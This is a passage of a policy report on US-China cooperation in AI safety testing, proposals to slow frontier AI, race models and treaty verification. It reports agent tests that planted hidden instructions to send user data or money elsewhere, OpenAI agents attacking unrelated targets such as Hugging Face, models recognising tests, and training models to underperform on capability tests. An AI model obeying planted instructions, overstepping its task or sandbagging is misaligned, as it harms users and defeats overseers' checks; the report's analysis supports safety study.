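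The network published its third test, which covered AI agents, in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led one half, which had 158 tasks in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were requests to commit a crime. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's data or money elsewhere.

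Two models graded the agents. Human graders disagreed with one model on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23 to 41 percent. The models were usually too lenient. When an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, human graders failed it for starting, while a grading model might pass it because the agent had not finished. Two governments that relied on automatic grading could easily disagree about whether the same model was safe. In at least seven English cases, an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation.

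Britain led the other half of the testing, on hacking. British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on two public sets of hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate most. Taking away one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions made no significant difference, although one model did worse when the testers made its output more random. An agreement to test for hacking ability would therefore need to specify which test to use.

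These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether anyone should release a model. Institutes have worked in smaller groups on tests that inform release decisions. The American and British institutes, for example, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. The United States did not take part in the network's second and third tests, although the testers in the third used American software for one of the sets of puzzles.

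Institutes can also take part in a joint test without controlling it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test, translated material into Kiswahili and helped to analyse the hacking results, but there is no evidence that it ran a model itself. The last two tests included Mandarin, but no Chinese institute took part. If China joined such an exercise, it would be unlikely to accept a role limited to translation.

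The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. It covers how to choose a test, get a model to perform at its best, make results comparable and keep records, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Canadian institute argued separately that testers should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons. That would also be a sensible rule for exchanges with China.

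### Papers with American and Chinese authors

Ordinary academic work connects the two countries more closely than any of these projects does. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign author, but among those that do, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of co-authors and was still ahead in 2022, the last year in the data.

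Across AI research as a whole, growth in joint work between American and Chinese scientists has slowed. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 counted about four times as many joint papers in 2021 as in 2010, but only 2.1 percent more than in 2020. The magazine WIRED found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. One conference can't establish a trend, but the figures suggest that joint work has continued despite worsening relations, but has grown more slowly than the field.

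### Rating the dangers of joint research

Bucknall and colleagues examine whether governments should encourage such work in AI safety. They begin with the reasons why rivals have cooperated on important technology before:

- Some dangers are beyond either side alone. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency.
- Both sides may want fewer surprises. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, with sensors of an agreed resolution.
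- Some projects cost too much for one country, such as the International Space Station.

AI safety fits the first two reasons better than the third, because the United States and China can each afford their own research.

Bucknall and colleagues then rate four kinds of research by the four dangers they see in joint work.

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
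|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

"Protocols" means written procedures and standards, and "infrastructure" means shared software or computing power. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and research on verification are best suited to cooperation between rivals, but they do not advise against the other two subjects. Their ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. The ratings cover only the dangers of cooperation, so a subject can rate as safe because working on it together would achieve very little.

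A shared protocol for testing hacking ability shows how the criteria work. American and Chinese specialists could agree on how many attempts a model gets at each task, how much computing it may use, which tools it has and how testers report the results. This agreement would not make any model better at hacking. Each side would test its own models at home with its own secret tasks, without revealing flaws in its networks or giving the other side access to its systems. The remaining danger is that one country writes the standard to suit its own companies.

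The danger grows if the two sides also share ways to get the best performance from a model. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a prompt and is now built into the instructions of some reasoning models. A Chinese developer that learned a new technique from American testers could use it in its products the next day.

Joint work on the internals of a frontier model is much riskier. Bucknall and colleagues don't assess it, but their criteria are easy to apply. Suppose the same specialists want to find out whether an American model hides that it has recognised a test. They would need to see its internal activity while it runs, and probably its weights.

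Their findings might help developers correct the model's mistakes, which would make it more capable as well as safer. Anyone who copied the weights would have the finished model, so China could close a gap of about six months in an afternoon. The work would also expose design choices that the developer keeps secret. Someone who knows a model's internals that well is also well placed to find ways around its safeguards. The project would score worse than anything in the table on at least two of the four counts.

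Yet the scientists could study the same question on a model whose weights are already public, and many of the best such models are Chinese. Each side could then use the published method on its own secret models. This would remove most of the danger of theft. However, a method that works on an open model may fail on a more capable one, and neither side could see the other's results.

### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

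A subject that is safe to cooperate on is of little use if only one side cares about it. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for shared concerns in 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included laws, regulations, technical standards, two draft Chinese AI laws written by scholars, and papers from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, OpenAI and Anthropic. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country said to its own people.

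Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two of them then independently rated the overlap between the countries' views on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed any ratings that differed.

| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting many groups |
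| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, labels on AI content |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, liability |

The strong overlaps are on the least contentious subjects, such as software reliability, which every government wants. The moderate overlaps matter more for a race, but the two countries approach those subjects differently. Both worried about AI and chemical weapons, for example, but a Chinese state research institute's safety test listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also covers gambling and pornography. The American approach was to assess how much easier a model makes it to build a weapon than a web search does. A model that refuses every blunt question about nerve agents might pass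 the Chinese test and still fail the American one if a patient user could get the same help through harmless-looking questions.

American documents described outside audits as desirable because the auditor is independent, while Chinese documents described them as an option for companies that can't do the testing themselves.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that governments discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep models from terrorists and criminals, while standards bodies handle reliability. This division fits the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues quite well, because work on reliability reveals few secrets. However, the two papers are not independent, because Saad Siddiqui is a lead author of both. He also works at the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind IDAIS, so he has a professional interest in dialogue.

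### What has changed since 2025

Much of the American half of the comparison came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump cancelled in January 2025, before the paper appeared. For a while, the overlap on testing seemed to have shrunk.

Washington returned to the subject in 2026 because of what models could do. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess it, and that it had already asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their hacking abilities. China Daily points to the Chinese government's revised 2025 framework, which classifies AI risks and countermeasures, and to voluntary commitments by 17 companies. The two governments probably have more in common on dangerous capabilities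 now than their 2024 documents showed, and Bessent has since proposed that they exchange testing practices.

The ratings also need revising. The "moderate" rating for the danger of exposing secrets now looks too low for hacking tests. Public puzzles were a reasonable test when the network ran its exercise in 2025, but a test that still challenges the best models may have to use real, undisclosed flaws, which no intelligence service would hand to a rival. Work on protocols has become more urgent. Bucknall and colleagues suggested a common definition of an AI incident as a good subject for joint work, and the incident channel agreed in September 2026 still lacks one.

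### Have scientists ever moved a government?

Nuclear testing provides the best precedent. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration doubted that such instruments could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to police a treaty limit. In 1988 the two governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. A treaty that had gone unratified since 1974 came into force in 1990.

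Mikhail Gorbachev was an unusually willing partner for the scientists, since he had already stopped Soviet tests on his own initiative. They showed both governments in practice how Americans could work at a Soviet test site, though they were not the reason he wanted an agreement.

For AI, the evidence that unofficial talks influence governments is mostly that government action followed them. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, discussed AI risks with Xi in July 2023, and four months later Xi and Biden agreed to hold talks. In July 2024, four months after the scientists set out their red lines in Beijing, China's Communist Party called for oversight systems to keep AI safe. Both actions have other plausible explanations, and the Party does not publish its reasons.

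The American record is less encouraging. The United States stopped backing the International AI Safety Report. Several dangers that had been only theoretical were becoming real at the time, Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Months later, fear of Mythos helped revive the talks, so officials responded faster to one model than they had to two editions of a careful report.

Still, officials who become alarmed need something to propose and are likely to use whatever scientists have already worked out. The red lines, the network's guide and a draft definition of an incident could all be useful then, which is a good reason to prepare them while governments show little interest.

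### Can safety research be kept apart?

Safety and capability often improve together. To make models more helpful and less harmful, developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers have used it to train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and it also made the chatbots pleasant and obedient enough to sell to millions of people. Making an agent more reliable reduces accidents and allows a company to give it more important work.

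Separating research by subject therefore works badly, and considering what crosses the border is more practical. A rival learns very little about how to build a better model from a reporting form, a definition or a list of dangers to test for, but a great deal from training methods, weights and techniques for getting more out of a model. Papers are in between, but a rival can read a published paper whether or not one of its own scientists helped to write it. Joint work adds the knowledge that never gets into the paper, such as which approaches failed.

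The benefits can also be hard to assign to one country. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing found a way to train much deeper neural networks. An American company paid for the work, researchers in China did it, and developers around the world used it.

A government may also decide that it is worth giving a rival some help, as the United States did with its early nuclear safety devices. If a Chinese model that escaped control would endanger Americans, Washington might reasonably share a method of preventing the escape, even if the method made Chinese models slightly better. The decision depends on whether it fears such an accident more than losing part of its lead.

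## Proposals to slow or limit AI, and how they could be checked

In September 2026, several people who build America's frontier models said publicly that they wanted to slow down because they feared an accident. They were asking for limits on development, the most demanding level of cooperation. By the end of the month, they had a voluntary code that sets no limits.

### The calls of September 2026

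Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, started the debate on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

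Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so he thought an extra year or two would be well spent, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models.

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, which would require some relief from antitrust law. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible levels for that agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on self-improvement.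 According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls and stronger protection against theft, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reports that Elon Musk, whose AI company is part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". He proposed no measure of his own, and The New Indian Express notes that none of that weekend's endorsements named a rate of progress. It also reports that in August Musk was one of three executives who telephoned Trump to stop a proposed body for industry self-regulation.

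Trump wanted AI companies to keep going. He told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", but said some guardrails were possible. He then called fears about AI "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The same article reports a better argument from David Sacks, that a company whose unreleased models are frightening enough to justify slowing down should do so and stop pretending to need anyone's permission.

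On 29 September Trump said he would "never stifle" AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

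Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have a board committee make sure the problems are fixed. The accord does not require companies to train new models more slowly. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reported that Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than each company grading its own.

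Beijing replied to Amodei two days after his essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and called for the technology's "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) explains that Guo was answering a question about the essay, which called a Chinese lead a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting China's chips. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The essay also contained an offer to China, but Chinese officials responded to its plan to contain the country, so their reply was not quite a refusal to slow down.

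At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but asked Congress for a law limiting the speed of self-improvement. Anthropic had by then delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei called that a substantial delay in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). So Sacks was right that a company can slow down alone, at least for six weeks, though it is much more doubtful that it could do so for a year.

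### Support for human control is not support for slowing down

| | On human control | On slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Outside evaluators, and people kept in the loop when AI builds AI | For it, if the United States keeps its lead |
| Altman | The same evaluators | For it |
| Musk | Signed the accord | Agreed with Amodei, without a measure |
| Trump | Some guardrails, and humans involved in major military operations | Against it |
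| Chinese government | AI should stay under human control | Has not backed it |

Nearly everybody supports some form of human control, which makes agreement on slowing AI look closer than it is. A laboratory can keep a person in charge of every training run without slowing down, starting each run the day after the last one ends. Al Bannai's proposal in Abu Dhabi, which calls for testing without any slowdown, is consistent for the same reason.

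A limit on recursive self-improvement would serve both aims, slowing AI and keeping it under human control. If AI systems do research faster than people can follow it, people can stay in control only by slowing the systems down. Xi has asked for human control over the development of AI as a whole, so a Chinese negotiator could accept such a limit without calling it a slowdown. Trump might also find a limit presented this way easier to accept, since he has objected to stifling growth rather than to keeping humans in charge.

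### Why a leader cuts safety

Sacks assumes that a worried company or country can be careful without losing the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when this is true. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

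A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can still win if it chooses a level of safety just below *s* − *d*, and that is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it, because the AI would be safe with that probability. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore undercuts the leader when

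*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as possible without provoking this. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses *s* = min(1, *d*/*e*). Armstrong and colleagues find this same equilibrium for teams that know each other's capabilities.

With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
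|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40 percent |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | None |

No one in the model is naturally reckless, and the leader would prefer full safety in every row. It gives up full safety because a bitter rival would otherwise overtake it.

The formula also shows why Amodei's plan is both attractive and risky. Chip controls can increase the lead, *d*, which lets the leader be more careful. If they also make the rival more hostile, enmity, *e*, rises too. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity grows from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the race becomes more dangerous despite the longer lead.

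### More competitors and better information

According to the abstract, reprinted in *AI arms race*, more teams can increase the danger, and so can more information. The first result follows from the formula. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is two in three with two teams, three in four with three teams and five in six with five. More teams usually means a smaller gap between first and second, which leaves the leader less room for safety precautions. The danger is lower when skill counts for more than risk-taking. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, for example, the average chance of disaster with two teams drops to about 23 percent.

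A less intuitive finding is that information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose there are two teams, again with capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity at 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to 67 percent, because in a close race the leader can see how little safety it can keep without losing its lead.

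Inspectors could make a race worse by telling each side how close the other is. But in the model, the teams learn only about each other's capabilities, and neither can make a binding promise about safety, so it doesn't show that all openness is harmful. An inspector who reports only whether a country has kept to the limit, and keeps its test scores confidential, would provide the useful information while withholding most of what could be harmful.

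Later work gives some support to the idea that the state of the race matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Players who fell behind became more willing to take the unsafe option. This result fits the situation that Roussel and colleagues described, in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints, although people in a game are not governments. The New Indian Express describes Amodei's essay as a plan for that situation. It also notes that in Roussel and colleagues' model, the sprint ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting the follower's supply of chips does not end it.

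### What an agreement could limit

Negotiators could put a number on several different things, and each leaves a way round.

| Limit | Possible rule | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A ceiling on each country's stock of advanced chips | Hide chips, or find methods that need fewer |
| Training runs | No run above a set number of calculations | Split a run up, or improve a finished model in small steps |
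| Capabilities | No model that can break into a well-defended bank unaided | Train the model to do badly on the test |
| Deployment | A waiting period before a new model may do certain work | Use the model secretly inside the laboratory |

A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest to express. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a figure that the largest runs have since passed. Nvidia's H100 chip, the standard one at the time, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. If a treaty banned runs of 10²⁶ calculations, a violator with 100,000 of these chips could complete one in about 29 days, drawing roughly 140 megawatts. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about 290 days but draw only 14 megawatts, which is easy to hide in an industrial district.

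Such a limit on computing also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing a given model needs to a third each year, then after two years a training run just under the limit would produce a model that once took nine times as much computing. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly and would argue over each reduction.

Amodei's speed limit belongs in the last row of the table. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend (Freedom Bunker). He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which is reasonable because the rule restrains a fast process much more than a slow one. However quickly AI could design its successor, a 14-day wait between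 generations allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four.

The exemption for safety work is the weak point, because safety research often improves capability too, and a laboratory in a hurry could describe much of its work as safety. A foreign government would also find this rule very hard to check, since a breach happens inside a company's building when one program helps write another.

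### How inspectors could check it

Advanced chips are the most promising place to start, because few companies can make them. A register would record each chip's number, owner and address from the day it left the factory, and inspectors would visit data centres to see whether the chips were there. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a country had diverted 5 percent of its registered chips, a random check of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had diverted 1 percent, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance.

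A chip register misses unrecorded chips, including those that were smuggled, sold before the register began, or made in a factory that a government keeps secret. Secret production becomes a larger gap as China builds its own chip industry. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show what it is calculating.

To check what a data centre has declared about its work, inspectors need to get inside. They could compare its electricity use with its records, look at how the chips are connected, and choose a short stretch of the declared work for the operator to repeat while they watch. If the result differed, the declaration was probably false. Evaluators who worked in the building all year would notice more than visiting inspectors. But inspectors and evaluators can check only the sites they know about, and American companies would worry about what a Chinese inspector might learn. That worry would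 be justified if the inspector saw training methods.

Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, because a large one needs a substation, cooling equipment and a great deal of construction, and gives off heat. But satellites can't show what a data centre is used for. The New Indian Express observes that one where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Satellites may also miss several small sites, or one inside an existing factory.

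Inspectors could also learn what a model is for from the people who work on it. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, Hürriyet Daily News reported. An agreement could give people like Coxon a confidential line to the inspectors and protect them from dismissal. These measures would help much less in China, where an engineer who told foreigners about a secret programme would risk prison. Americans who disclosed secret programmes could face criminal penalties too, but the American press would publish the story. If a treaty relied mostly on whistleblowers, inspectors could therefore monitor the United States far more closely than China.

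No method is good enough alone, but a cheat has to escape all of them. If a register, satellites and informants each had an independent 15 percent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 39 percent. In Gan's example, 32 percent was enough to deter cheating. Even a modest chance can matter to a company that depends on its reputation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models rival teams that divide a market according to their speed, where an unsafe team gets nothing if it is exposed. A team that doubled its speed by skipping precautions would take two-thirds of the market instead of half. A one-in-four chance of exposure would bring its expected share back down to half, leaving aside the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first. A state that expects to gain a decisive military advantage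 would be much harder to deter.

The choice of inspector matters as much as the method. Bank examiners, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work for the supervisor, not the bank. Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Accenture may do the job well, but Beijing has no reason to trust an auditor paid by Anthropic, just as Washington would have no reason to trust one paid by DeepSeek. The two governments would have to pay the inspectors from a common fund, and either choose them together or each choose those who inspect the other country.

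### Uranium, missiles and the Baruch Plan

Inspectors have not always detected secret nuclear programmes, although Al Olama's comparison with uranium assumes that the world finds out when a country enriches it to weapons grade. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq regularly in the 1980s but missed a large secret programme, parts of it at a site inspectors were visiting, because they looked only at what Iraq had declared. They learned its extent after the 1991 war. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. After the failure in Iraq, governments negotiated an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, but it applies only to countries that accept it.

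Inspectors nevertheless have advantages with uranium that they would lack with AI. Instruments can measure how much of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The share is 0.7 percent in natural uranium, typically 3 to 5 percent in power station fuel, and usually around 90 percent in bombs. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb, so it knows how large a loss to look for. Nobody has found an equivalent of enrichment for AI. The same chips in the same building can run a hospital's software and, later that day, train a dangerous model. Theft would also be harder to detect, because copying a model leaves the original in place, while stealing uranium leaves a gap in the accounts.

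Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical, scarce and hard to make. The comparison is useful for a register of chips, but rather misleading for any measure that depends on what the chips are used for.

The first attempt to control nuclear energy failed for political reasons before anyone could try the inspections. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan that December, and the plan went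 no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Stalin might have refused any plan, since he was already building a bomb and spies had told him a lot about the American one. But the order of the steps in the Baruch Plan made refusal easy, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States kept its weapons and knowledge. An agreement in which China accepted inspections while American chip controls stayed in place would look much the same to Beijing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that Washington be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The Soviet case suggests that a threat won't be enough unless China also has something to gain.

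The limits that did succeed were narrower. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union had offered two or three a year, the United States wanted seven, and both went on testing underground for decades.

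The SALT agreement of May 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side counted the other's silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. The Soviet Union could keep 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, partly because the Americans were ahead in ways that the agreement didn't count. Their largest lead was in the number of warheads on each missile. A missile with three warheads still used one launcher, so both countries were able to add thousands of warheads over the following years.

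Amodei offers SALT as a model for his speed limit, but The New Indian Express rightly objects that satellites can count missiles, while nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement. A ceiling on the number of very large data centres would be closer to SALT, because satellites could count them fairly well. Developers would then try to get more from each data centre, just as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. The ceiling would not stop the race, but it would probably slow it for a few years, and it would give inspectors and officials practice in working together.

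### The case for a limit

The people who gain least from an AI race bear much of its danger. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they harmed a company that was not an OpenAI customer, so OpenAI would not have lost customers over it. Courts can make a developer pay for harm afterwards, but no developer could afford to pay for a catastrophe. Limits on AI apply before any harm occurs, which matters a great deal if the harm can't be undone.

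Racing also makes it harder to make AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, hinders joint safety research between the United States and China, and could push officials to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too, which reduces the lead it hopes to gain.

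The race model also supports slowing down together, because both teams can slow by the same amount without changing who wins. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader in a race chooses a safety of 0.6, and the result is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower. If both agree on full safety, the leader still wins, but the result is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. Both are better off, and the United States keeps the lead that Trump cares about. Slowing down alone, as Sacks advises, can't achieve this because it would give the follower a chance to win.

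### Cheats and incumbents

The same numbers support the best argument that a limit would favour cheats. Once both sides have agreed on full safety, the follower could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.7 and win, which is worth about 0.7 to it instead of 0.5. If discovery sends both sides back to the race, where the follower gets 0.3, inspectors need a 50 percent chance of catching it to deter it. The leader has no reason to cheat, because it wins anyway. Americans fear that China would cheat in this way, and today's methods probably can't give inspectors a 50 percent chance of detecting anything less obvious than a very large data centre.

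The follower's share makes a large difference, however. With an enmity of 1, a safe American victory is worth nothing to the follower, so only certain detection would deter it from cheating. With an enmity of 0.3, finishing second honestly is worth as much as cheating, so almost no inspection is needed. Salib and Goldstein's threat would help in the middle of this range. If being caught left the cheater with 0.1 instead of 0.3, a 33 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Sharing the winnings would help across the whole range, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to such a promise among companies. States could offer chips, access to the best models or a guaranteed share of any medicines AI discovers. Washington has offered China none of these in return for restraint, and selling chips for a percentage of the revenue isn't such an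 offer.

Other critics expect limits to protect the companies that are already ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed only at frontier laboratories, which can afford large legal teams, would let those laboratories write the rules and shut newcomers out. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition is producing a dangerous race but doesn't want its apparent winner, a company about to sell shares to the public, to set the pace. The New Indian Express writes that, for a country in third place such as India, every measure to slow China also slows everyone else.

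These suspicions are fair, but they apply to some limits more than others. A licence that every developer must obtain favours large companies, since they can spread the cost. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier affects only the leading developers, so a start-up in Bangalore or a laboratory in Hangzhou could go on working while Anthropic waited. Le Pogam distrusts rules aimed only at the frontier, but this one would do little to entrench the leader. Washington would dislike it because it would let China catch up, while China would dislike a rule that bound everyone equally because it would keep China behind.

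Changing the number at which the limit is set would not remove this conflict. Negotiators could reduce it by letting countries that are behind narrow the gap before the limit applies to them, as SALT let the Soviet Union keep more launchers. An American president would then have to defend a treaty that deliberately gave up part of the country's lead, which Trump has said he wants to keep.
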